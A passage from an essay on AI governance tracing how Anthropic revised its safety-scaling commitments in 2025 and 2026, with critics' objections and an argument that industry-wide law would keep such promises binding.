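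Anthropic kept an important part of the promise in May 2025. It couldn't rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help someone trying to make a biological weapon, so it released the model under stricter protections than it had used before. Shortly before the release, however, it had narrowed the security standard to exclude some threats from insiders. Anthropic could describe this change as a correction based on experience, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just as it was about to apply.

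In February 2026, Anthropic made a much larger change by dropping its general promise to pause unilaterally. The third version of the policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest safeguards are mostly in the second group. In return, Anthropic promised to publish a safety roadmap and regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases.

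Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one careful company could leave the least careful developers in the lead. It also argued that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that some of the planned safeguards might be impossible without government help, and that governments had been slow to act. These are serious reasons. The 2023 policy was based on the expectation that other companies and governments would adopt similar rules, which turned out to be largely wrong. An unrevisable promise might have taken one of the more cautious companies out of frontier development without making anyone safer.

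Critics objected that a promise to pause is most useful when pausing is expensive, and that competition will always give companies a reason not to pause. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, liked its emphasis on public reporting but worried that without clear thresholds the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. The public now has a promise of information in place of a promise of action, and the information helps only if someone other than the company can act on it.

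Competition has the same effect as a shift in bargaining power, because it raises what the promisor would lose by keeping its word. The 20-in-100 formula could run into this problem if it bound only one company, which could argue that paying a fifth of its AI income would make it lose the market to rivals that paid nothing. Anthropic still makes this kind of argument about slowing down. Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own, but will limit the pace of its research only if the whole industry does. A law that applied to every developer would remove that excuse, and the company that made the promise would no longer have the power to revise it.
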